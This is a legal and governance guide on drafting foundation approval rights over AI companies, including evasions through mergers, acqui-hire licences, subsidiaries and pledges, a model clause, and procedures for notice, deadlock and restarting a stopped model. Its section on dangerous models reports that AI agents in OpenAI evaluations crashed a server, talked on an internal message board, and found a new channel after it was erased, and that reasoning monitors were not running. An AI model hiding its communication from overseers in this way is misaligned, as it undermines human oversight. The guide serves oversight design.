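The protective provisions at Juniper Financial, a credit card company, were not drafted as this guide recommends. By 2002 Juniper needed money, and only its controlling investor, the Canadian bank CIBC, would provide it. According to *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (Noble, 2002), Juniper first considered amending its certificate to create new senior shares. When it realised that the junior preferred holders could use their protective provisions to block this, it planned a merger with a subsidiary set up for the purpose.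 The merger would rewrite the certificate, reduce the junior holders' stake from about 29% to 7%, and cut the sum they would receive first in a liquidation from about $115 million to $15 million.

The venture capital firm Benchmark asked for an injunction to stop Juniper's merger. It relied partly on a clause that required a class vote before Juniper could "authorize or issue" senior shares. Noble called this argument "appealing and rational", but he refused the injunction the day before the merger was due because the clause did not mention mergers and the drafters should have known the *Avatex* guide. He also cited an earlier case in which "or otherwise" had not been enough because the word "merger" was missing. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his ruling in 2003. Business Law Today warns that without a phrase such as "including by merger or otherwise", a company can use a merger to get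 round all of its preferred stock's protective provisions.

Judges look past the form of a series of sales but not of a merger. In both kinds of case, though, they refused to add a protection that the drafters could have written but did not.

### Could a merger change OpenAI's mission?

The memorandum between the California Attorney General and OpenAI quotes much of the wording of the Foundation's six approvals. The words "by way of merger or otherwise" appear in the sixth item, on changes to the certificate and bylaws, but not in the second, which requires approval to "amend any provision of Article III (Public Benefit)", the article that contains the mission.

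Suppose OpenAI merged into a new subsidiary, and each share became an identical share in the subsidiary. The subsidiary's certificate would repeat the Foundation's six approvals word for word but contain a weaker Article III. Following the reasoning in *Warner* and *Benchmark*, the company could argue that nobody had amended Article III. It could add that the drafters knew how to mention mergers, since they did so four items later.

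The sixth item might not help the Foundation. It applies only to a change that disproportionately harms the rights of the Class N holder as such, and here those rights would not change. The company would say that the new mission affected every stockholder equally.

The third item covers any "Deemed Liquidation Event", which normally includes mergers. The memorandum doesn't define the term, but the NVCA's standard definition excludes a merger after which the old stockholders still hold most of the votes. In this example they would hold all of them. If OpenAI's certificate follows that definition, the item would not cover this merger, though it would cover one with an outside company that took control.

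The third item also lacks any rule on related transactions, so the company could argue that each of several small sales was immaterial.

The certificate itself may not have this gap. The memorandum describes the approvals "as further described in definitive documents", and American lists often begin with words that apply to every item. The NVCA's model begins by forbidding the company to take any listed action "directly or indirectly", whether by merger or by other means. If OpenAI's certificate has a similar opening, the Foundation is protected against this gap.

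The Foundation also appoints the directors who would have to propose the merger, and it could try to remove them. The memorandum says the company's mission "will be identical" to the nonprofit's, so the Attorney General could object if the two missions differed. But the stockholder vote that the Delaware Code requires on a merger would give the Foundation little protection, because other stockholders could outvote its stake of about 26%.

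A trick of this kind could matter even though nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If a merger needed no consent, then on a literal reading the directors would not have to decide on it again as Foundation directors, and California's Attorney General would not get 21 days' notice.

### Licences that come with the staff

Several AI companies have in effect changed hands without a sale. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the chatbot developer Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's shareholders kept their shares, and the company kept its models and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

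In August 2024 Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, and about 30 of its 130 staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language technology. Google reportedly paid around $2.7 billion, much of which went to Character.AI's investors. Nvidia made a similar agreement in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder, its president and other employees, reportedly for $20 billion. Groq said it would continue as an independent company.

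Tarn's certificate, which covers sales and exclusive licences, would not have applied to any of these deals. Each buyer got the technology and the people most able to develop it, while the seller kept the legal right to compete but was much less able to do so.

Competition law can treat a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger. The British test is whether two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", so the authority didn't need to find a sale. It then cleared the deal because it expected no substantial loss of competition. The European Commission also thought the arrangement counted as a merger, but took no decision after the referring member states withdrew their requests. American officials reportedly looked into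 the Inflection and Character.AI deals. No regulator seems to have published a finding against Google or Nvidia over their deals.

To cover such deals, founders can make reserved matters of the things a buyer wants that only the company can give, such as a licence and a promise not to sue. Without these, the buyer gets only the engineers it hires, and it risks a lawsuit if they bring the company's secrets with them. Simply forbidding staff to leave would not work, because California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most promises not to work for a competitor.

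### Subsidiaries, options and pledges

A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary needs no stockholder vote by default, and the parent's certificate does not bind the subsidiary directly. Tarn could put its newest model into a subsidiary with 100 shares and have the subsidiary issue 150 new shares to the cloud company. The cloud company would then own 60% of the subsidiary (150 of 250 shares), although Tarn had sold nothing. The clause should treat losing control of a subsidiary as a disposal of everything the subsidiary holds, and should require Tarn to put the same restrictions into the subsidiary's own certificate.

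If Tarn grants the cloud company an option to buy a model in three years, ownership doesn't change at signing, and when the company exercises the option, Tarn has no decision left to make. The approval therefore has to come before Tarn grants the option, and the clause should count the model's full value, however unlikely the purchase seems. A right of first refusal, which lets its holder match any other offer, needs the same treatment because it can discourage rival bidders.

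A pledge can also work as a disguised sale. If Tarn borrows $8 billion against its model weights and fails to repay, the lender can take or sell the weights, and Tarn may say that it never sold anything. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the Class B holders of the display company Stream TV, who had a class vote on disposals, were entitled to vote before the company transferred its assets to its secured creditors. The following year the legislature made it easier for a company in default to transfer pledged assets without a stockholder vote, so a clause should now expressly mention security and its enforcement.

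### A full clause

Suppose Tarn's original restriction read as follows:

> The Company shall not sell all or a material part of its assets without the Foundation's approval.

The founders could replace it with the version below. The numbers are again placeholders, and "Reference Licence" has the same meaning as in the openness clause.

> 1. Without the Foundation's prior written approval, neither the Company nor any entity it controls may agree to or complete any of the following, directly or indirectly, whether by sale, licence, amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, issue of shares or otherwise:
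>
> (a) a Disposal of a Core Model;
>
> (b) a Disposal of any other asset, if its Value and the Value of all Related Disposals together exceed 5% of the Group Value;
>
> (c) a merger, consolidation or conversion of the Company, or a change in who controls it;
>
> (d) a Team Transfer; or
>
> (e) any other transaction that has substantially the same effect as one listed above.
>
> 2. "Disposal" means any act that gives another person ownership of an asset, exclusive rights in it for any use, a copy of a model's weights, security over the asset, or an option or other right to obtain any of these. It includes any act after which the Company no longer controls an entity that holds the asset.
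>
> 3. "Core Model" means the most capable AI model that the Company or an entity it controls has trained, and every model that any of them finished training in the past 24 months.
>
> 4. "Related Disposals" means all other Disposals by the Company and the entities it controls:
>
> (a) to anyone, in the past 12 months;
>
> (b) to the same person, its Affiliates or anyone acting with them, in the past five years; and
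>
> (c) under the same plan, at any time.
>
> A Disposal stops counting once the Foundation has approved it.
>
> 5. "Value" means the price, including anything other than cash, or the market value if that is higher. "Group Value" means the market value of the Company and the entities it controls, measured at the date of the earliest Related Disposal or the date of the latest Disposal, whichever gives the lower value. An independent valuer decides any dispute.
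>
> 6. "Team Transfer" means a licence, a release of legal claims or a payment to stockholders that forms part of an arrangement under which another person and its Affiliates hire more than 20% of the Company's research staff within 12 months.
>
> 7. An "Affiliate" of a person is any entity that controls the person, that the person controls, or that has the same controller as the person. "Control" means the power to direct an entity's decisions, whether through votes, contract or otherwise.
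>
> 8. Paragraph 1 does not apply to:
>
> (a) access to a model through the Company's online service, on terms open to all customers;
>
> (b) publication of a model under the Reference Licence;
>
> (c) a transfer to a subsidiary whose certificate contains this Article, while the Company owns all its shares;
>
> (d) security, if the lender has agreed in writing that enforcing it will need the same approval as a sale; or
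>
> (e) Disposals, other than of a Core Model, to one person and its Affiliates that total less than $100 million in five years.
>
> 9. The Company may describe a proposed transaction to the Foundation and ask whether it needs approval. If the Foundation answers in writing that it does not, that answer binds the Foundation, provided the description was accurate and complete.

The table applies the clause to the earlier examples.

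| Transaction | Result |
|---|---|
| Four licences of older models in months 0, 7, 14 and 21 | Tarn must ask in month 14, under paragraphs 1(b) and 4(b) |
| A merger with Tarn's own subsidiary that rewrites the certificate | Tarn must ask, under paragraph 1(c) |
| A non-exclusive licence to a buyer that hires most of the researchers | Tarn must ask, under paragraph 1(d), and also under 1(a) if the buyer gets the weights of a Core Model |
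| A subsidiary that holds the newest model issues 60% of its shares to a buyer | Tarn must ask, under the last sentence of paragraph 2 |
| An option over the newest model | Tarn must ask before granting it |

Paragraph 1(c) should not get in the way of ordinary acquisitions, because buyers usually merge the target with a subsidiary and not with themselves.

The clause still has gaps. A buyer could take 4.9% of the company, wait five years and take another 4.9%, unless the Foundation could show that both purchases were part of one plan. A buyer could also sign a licence, begin hiring a few months later, and deny any connection. Tarn could make its licences end automatically if the customer hired too many Tarn researchers, but competition authorities are suspicious of agreements that restrict hiring, so a lawyer would need to check that term. The 20% hiring limit also matters, because Google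 reportedly hired about 23% of Character.AI's staff, and a 25% limit would have missed that deal.

### The cost to honest deals

Paragraph 1(e) will worry any buyer's lawyer. A buyer can find out whether a company is merging, but whether a long supply contract has "substantially the same effect" as an exclusive licence is a matter of opinion. Buyers will offer less if a foundation might challenge the deal afterwards, and some will go elsewhere. Courts take this kind of uncertainty seriously. Judge Winter argued that lasting uncertainty about standard bond terms would reduce the value of all such bonds and raise the cost of borrowing. Delaware courts are willing to judge each legal route separately, which also reduces uncertainty because planners know in advance which votes they need.

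Replacing the effect test with a purpose test would reduce the uncertainty. Approval would be necessary only if the company chose a structure to avoid asking for it. Honest deals would then be safe, but the Foundation would have to prove a motive. Liberty's bondholders failed to prove a plan even with the chairman's public statements as evidence, and an approver with a small staff and no access to the company's emails would find it even harder.

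Winter's argument also applies less strongly to a reserved matter than to a bond. Thousands of strangers may hold a company's bonds, and the company cannot ask them all what a clause means. Liberty had to sue to find out, and got a final answer in September 2011, fifteen months after it announced the deal. Tarn has only one approver, the Foundation, and can ask it under paragraph 9. The buyer can make the Foundation's written answer a condition of paying.

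The company writes the description in a request for an advance ruling, so the ruling should protect only the deal described, and a change to the price or the parties should require a new request. A cautious Foundation may also rule that everything needs approval, which would leave the company in the same position as under a much longer list.

Safe harbours, such as those in paragraph 8, settle common cases without anyone having to ask, but companies can use them to get around the clause. Juniper's certificate gave the junior holders a vote on mergers into other companies, except wholly owned subsidiaries. The exception must have looked harmless, since corporate groups often reorganise, but Juniper then used a merger with its own subsidiary to dilute those holders. Paragraph 8(c) therefore protects a transfer to a subsidiary only while Tarn owns all of the subsidiary and the subsidiary is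 bound by the same restrictions. The $100 million limit applies to each buyer, so Tarn cannot avoid it by splitting a sale to one customer into small pieces.

Founders whose approver protects only financial interests could reasonably leave out paragraph 1(e), because damages can usually make up for one deal that escapes approval, and a clearer clause will make it cheaper to raise capital. A foundation that protects access to a technology has more reason to keep the paragraph, since it may have no way to get the model back. Nobody drafting a list in 2020 would have thought to include "non-exclusive licence plus most of the staff", and the next structure will probably be just as unfamiliar.

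## Running the approval process

Suppose Tarn has adopted the clauses drafted above, and the cloud company renews its $2 billion offer for the newest model. The sale needs the Tarn Foundation's approval, but the Foundation doesn't know about it yet. Someone at Tarn has to notice that the list applies, and the people working on the deal have the least incentive to check.

Tarn could give this job to its general counsel, who would check every large contract against the list and keep a register of doubtful cases. The chief executive would sign a statement each quarter confirming that the company had taken no listed decision without approval. Staff who think the general counsel has missed something need a way to tell the Foundation directly.

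The request should let the Foundation decide without having to ask for basic facts. For the model sale, it would include:

- the full draft contract and any side agreements;
- the items on the list that apply;
- the board's minutes, including any dissent, and the alternatives it rejected;
- the expected effect on hospitals and universities;
- the name of any director or manager who would profit personally;
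- the date by which Tarn needs an answer, with the reason for it, since a false deadline is an easy way to hurry an approver.

The Foundation's staff check that the request is complete, its own advisers study the contract, and its board hears Tarn's executives and then decides without them in the room. The board should answer with a signed resolution that identifies the draft contract, gives reasons and states when any approval expires. An approval of a $2 billion sale in March should not cover a $1.2 billion sale to the same buyer in October. If the Foundation approves on condition that hospitals keep their prices for five years, the condition must appear in the sale contract, or it will not bind the buyer.

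### The notice procedure at OpenAI

Paragraphs 19 and 20 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General are a useful public model of such a procedure, one level higher. The OpenAI Foundation is the approver here, and it must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to:

1. a change of control of the for-profit company;
2. any change to the mission in the company's certificate;
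3. an amendment to the certificate that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce the rights of Class N stock in any other way;
4. a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice must contain all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. If a notice arrives after 5 p.m., or on a weekend or holiday, the office treats it as filed on the next business day. Suppose the Foundation sent notice of a merger at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027. The filing date would be Monday 8 March, and the Foundation could consent on 29 March at the earliest. If it had left out a side agreement and supplied it only on 24 March, it would have to wait until 14 April.

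This rule gives the Foundation a good reason to send everything at once. But the memorandum sets no deadline for the office to say whether a notice is complete, so the Foundation could wait 21 days, consent, and then learn that the clock had never started. Tarn's version should give the Foundation five business days to list what is missing. After that the clock would run, unless Tarn had concealed something.

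The Attorney General may hire experts, and the Foundation must reimburse the office's reasonable direct costs, including administrative ones. The Foundation therefore pays for the review, although the company usually wants the deal. Tarn should pay a fixed sum in advance into an account that the Foundation controls, because an approver that has to bill the company after each refusal may start to spend less on advice.

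Paragraph 19 gives the Attorney General time and information but no express veto. After 21 days the Foundation may consent over the office's objection, and the office would then have to go to court and rely on the Foundation's duties as a charity or on a breach of the memorandum. The threat of a lawsuit is still considerable, because few buyers would want to complete a merger while a state was asking a judge to stop it.

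The four items on the Attorney General's list do not match the six decisions that need the Foundation's approval. The list includes a move of the company's headquarters, which is not among the six. If the company can move without the Foundation's consent, there may be no consent to give notice of. However, paragraph 1 separately commits OpenAI to stay in California, subject to the mission and the boards' duties. Conversely, the Foundation can approve a large sale of assets without telling the Attorney General's office, provided the sale doesn't change control or require one of the listed amendments.

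It is also unclear whether the Foundation could give up its Class N stock without notice. A surrender would not change the mission or move the headquarters, and it need not amend the certificate, since the rights could stay on paper with nobody to use them. The only remaining item is "a change of control", which the memorandum does not define. In ordinary language, control changes when the body that chooses the whole board gives up that power, and a court would probably agree. The Foundation could argue that it "consents" only to things the company proposes, whereas a surrender is the Foundation's own act. That argument is weak, but adding a fifth item that covers any surrender, transfer or conversion of the stock would rule it out.

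Before Anthropic listed, its Trust had less freedom to give up its powers. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the certificate then in force, converting the Trust's Class T share into common stock required the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares.

The Trust's notice rights were much weaker than the Attorney General's. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the certificate, found that the Trust had a right to five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half the voting power. Notice sent on a Thursday evening would have left the trustees three working days to find, appoint and brief new directors. According to loops, Anthropic also had to tell the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

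### When the approver doesn't answer

The company can't treat the OpenAI Foundation's silence as consent, because paragraph 7 requires "prior written approval". But if the Attorney General doesn't respond, the Foundation may go ahead after 21 days. Public law uses both rules too. In the United States, companies that notify the authorities of a large merger can usually complete it after 30 days unless the authorities have asked for more information. In Britain, certain acquisitions in sensitive industries, including AI, need the government's approval on national security grounds and are void if completed without it.

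Deemed approval, in which silence counts as consent, protects a company from a slow or absent approver. It also rewards a company for sending its request when nobody is reading. Suppose the Tarn Foundation fails to answer ten requests, one of which would do harm. Deemed approval would let the harmful one go ahead, while treating silence as refusal would block nine good ones. Treating silence as refusal is better whenever one wrong approval would do more harm than nine wrong refusals.

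| Decision | If the deadline passes without an answer |
|---|---|
| Selling the newest model, merging, or changing the mission | Refused |
| Restarting a model that the company stopped as dangerous | Refused, with a deadline of days |
| Selling other assets just above the threshold | Approved |
| Narrowing a licence for future versions only | Approved, if earlier versions keep their terms |
| A first, short extension of a policy deadline | Approved |

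If silence counts as approval, Tarn should have to send every member of the Foundation's board a reminder with this rule in the first line. The response period should pause while the board has too few members to act. Founders who dislike both rules can instead have unanswered requests go to a substitute, such as a retired judge, who must decide within ten days.

### Stopping and restarting a dangerous model

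The list should cover releasing or restarting a dangerous model but never stopping one, so that a delay leaves the model off.

Slow approval for restarts discourages managers from shutting down. If a shutdown costs Tarn $5 million a day, waiting 21 days to restart would cost $105 million, whereas waiting three days would cost $15 million. An engineer who expects the higher cost will want much stronger evidence before switching anything off. The Foundation therefore has to answer restart requests within days, and restarting after a proven false alarm should not need its approval.

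A three-day rule would hardly have slowed OpenAI in July 2026, when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days after agents crashed an internal server, but it would have required someone to explain in writing what caused the crash and why the patch was enough. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May and found another channel three days after the company erased the board. A reviewer might still have accepted the patch, but would have had a reason to ask about the messages.

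Emergencies sometimes require a company to act. Tarn might need to release a security fix before outside testers have had the twenty days that its safety policy promises them. An illustrative clause for both kinds of emergency, again with placeholder numbers, could read:

> 1. The Company may at any time stop, restrict or withdraw a model or test without approval if it believes this will reduce a risk of serious harm. It shall tell the Foundation within 24 hours and preserve the model and all related records.
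>
> 2. The Company may not resume what it stopped under paragraph 1 without the Foundation's prior written approval, unless the Evaluator certifies that the alarm was false. The Foundation shall answer a complete request within 72 hours. Failure to answer within that time counts as refusal.
>
> 3. The Company may take any other action that needs approval without that approval if waiting for an answer would probably cause death, serious injury or comparable harm, and if the action goes no further than necessary. This paragraph does not permit a Disposal, publication of a model's weights, or a change to the certificate.
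>
> 4. Permission under paragraph 3 ends after 14 days. The Company shall then reverse the action, unless the Foundation has approved it. The Company may not use paragraph 3 again on substantially the same facts.
>
> 5. Within 30 days of any use of paragraph 1 or 3, the Evaluator shall report on whether the Company's belief was reasonable. The Company shall publish a summary.

Paragraph 3 excludes irreversible acts because the exception's 14-day limit gives no protection against an act that nobody can undo.

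Tarn might also claim danger as an excuse to close its technology, so the openness clause limits the removal of published weights to 90 days unless the Evaluator finds a serious risk. The two clauses could still conflict even if Tarn acts honestly, since one might require it to restore the weights while the other forbade it. If the Foundation refuses a restart, the refusal should therefore also count as approval to keep the weights offline.

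### The approver's own staff and information

Five trustees who each give two days a month provide 120 days of work a year, and four full-time employees would add about 880. The extra time matters most for technical requests, where the approver has to know which questions to ask. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. A specialist with the test plan might have asked about monitoring before the tests began, but a part-time director reading board papers probably wouldn't have.

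The OpenAI Foundation can already ask the company for such staff, under an agreement that the company cannot end without the Foundation's written consent. The Foundation seems to have made little use of this right for oversight, and Not For Private Gain notes that by September it had not appointed a chief executive. Borrowed employees are an imperfect answer because they will return to the managers whose work they have criticised. The Foundation should use its right to obtain documents and access, and hire its own people to review what it obtains.

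An approver also needs regular information between requests. Under paragraph 18, senior company staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Tarn should add a duty to report serious incidents within a few days. Otherwise the Foundation may first learn of a pattern of failures while reviewing a request whose approval depends on there being no such pattern.

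### Conflicts of interest

Members who would gain from a decision should not vote on it, but that rule can leave few or no members to decide. At the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, it could have left Zico Kolter as the only voter. Founders should require enough members who are independent of the company to form a quorum, and name an outside substitute to decide if too many members have a conflict.

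A board with a separate vote needs separate advice just as much, because lawyers who negotiated a deal will mostly give the board reasons to approve it. At OpenAI, the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel provide the annual training for directors who serve on both the company's board and the Foundation's. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

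Anthropic's designers dealt with a similar conflict when they wrote the rules for amending the Trust. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees and the directors could change the arrangement together only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. This was presumably because the trustees would then have been negotiating with people they had chosen.

### Deadlock

A casting vote settles an even split among an approver's members, but it can shift power when a seat is empty. loops describes how this worked at Anthropic before the listing. The Trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats had been vacant since May 2026. The chief executive could break ties as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, who included the chief executive, he would have decided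 the matter. A tie on a reserved matter should therefore count as a refusal, and the casting vote should never belong to someone who works for the company.

Disagreements between the approver and the company need a different procedure. Two weeks of mediation costs little and may produce better terms, such as a sale that preserves hospital access. An independent expert can settle factual questions, such as an asset's value or whether a new policy is looser than the old one. Founders should not let an expert decide whether a sale is wise, because an expert who can override a refusal becomes the real approver. If mediation fails, the refusal should stand.

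The approver should make the final decision in disputes about its own resources, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Otherwise, the company could easily deny its overseer the resources it needs.

### Evidence from lenders and foundation-owned companies

Economists have studied lenders' vetoes more thoroughly than vetoes that protect a mission. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, examined 3,720 loan agreements between banks and American public companies. In 32% of them, the borrower needed its lenders' agreement to exceed a limit on capital spending. Companies invested less after accepting such a limit, and their market value and operating performance then improved. This suggests that an outside veto need not damage a business. But lenders imposed the limits more often on companies whose credit was deteriorating, and some of those might have recovered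 anyway.

Lenders and borrowers also renegotiate often. Roberts and Sufi found in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts* (2009) that more than 90% of long-term loan agreements were renegotiated before maturity. A bank has an incentive to answer a borrower's request because it wants repayment and future business. A foundation may lack that incentive, which is another reason to set deadlines for its decisions.

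Foundations control large companies in northern Europe, particularly in Denmark. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, studied more than a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations. They measured how separate each foundation's governance was from its company's, using features such as board overlap. Companies performed better financially where the separation was greater. The result is a correlation and concerns profit, so it cannot show that separate boards protect a mission, but it weakens the argument that good management requires overlapping boards.

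There are only a few cases from AI developers, such as the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested. Counting refusals also understates a veto's effect, because managers drop some proposals they expect an approver to reject.

### Waivers and periodic review

An approver can make the list ineffective by signing a single letter that approves future decisions in advance. For example, an investor might refuse to fund Tarn unless the Foundation approves in advance every sale over the next five years. Paragraph 7 of the OpenAI memorandum requires written approval but does not limit each approval to one transaction, although the full documents may. Tarn's certificate should limit each approval to one described transaction and make it expire after no more than six months. It should also state that the Foundation does not waive its right to object later by failing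 to object once.

A review every five years can remove items that no longer matter. The Foundation and Tarn's board should look at how many requests Tarn made, how long the answers took, and how often an answer changed the outcome. Forty approvals out of forty, each within a day, would suggest that the items were trivial or that nobody was reading the requests. If the two sides cannot agree on changes, the existing list should stay in force. Otherwise, Tarn could end the list by refusing to agree.

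Expiry dates can also have side effects. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, once the 450-day transition after the founders' departure ends, Anthropic will redeem both the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E shares without payment. If founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz concluded, both groups would lose that role at the same time. Drafters should check which other powers depend on the expiring shares before setting an expiry date.

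### Stock market listings

Venture investors' vetoes usually end when a company lists, because their preferred stock converts into common stock. A foundation's rights should therefore attach to a share that does not convert. They should also exist before the listing, since American exchanges restrict later changes that reduce public stockholders' voting rights. Companies normally rewrite their certificates of incorporation just before they list, so the approver needs a veto over the rewrite too.

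Anthropic's Trust kept its majority of board seats through the company's listing, according to The Tech Portal's first-day report, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has not yet listed. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "it may be a while", because some things it wants to do are probably easier as a private company. A listing would not end the memorandum, which ends only if both parties agree in writing. But the Foundation could still approve changes to its own rights while OpenAI prepares to list, after giving the Attorney General notice of any material reduction.

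A listing also creates a problem for an approver that owns ordinary shares. If the Tarn Foundation learned of an unannounced merger through a request for approval, it could not lawfully sell shares to fund its grants until the news was public. It should schedule its share sales in advance or leave them to a manager who never sees the requests.

### Five attempted evasions

Before adopting a list, founders should pay a lawyer who did not draft it to find ways around it. The list passes if the approver would learn of each attempt below in time to stop it. The last column applies the same test to the wording in OpenAI's memorandum, though the company's certificate and contracts may be stronger.

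| Attempted evasion | What the list needs | OpenAI's public wording |
|---|---|---|
| Split a sale into small parts | A rule that adds related deals together and counts everything the buyer gives | No such rule, so each part might count as immaterial |
| Use another legal form, such as a merger with a subsidiary or a licence that comes with the staff | Merger wording that covers every item, and a test of the deal's effect | Merger wording in only one of the six items |
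| Do nothing, by withholding the next model or missing a deadline | A veto over something the company wants to do, such as continuing to sell the model | Nothing in the six items |
| Overwhelm or empty the approver, with a 2,000-page request on 23 December or seats left vacant | A test of completeness, a deadline for filling seats, and silence as refusal on major decisions | Silence is refusal, because approval must be in writing |
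| Use an exception, or persuade the approver to give up its rights | Emergency powers that expire, approvals limited to one transaction, and an outsider's consent to any surrender | The Foundation may give up its Class N stock on its own decision |
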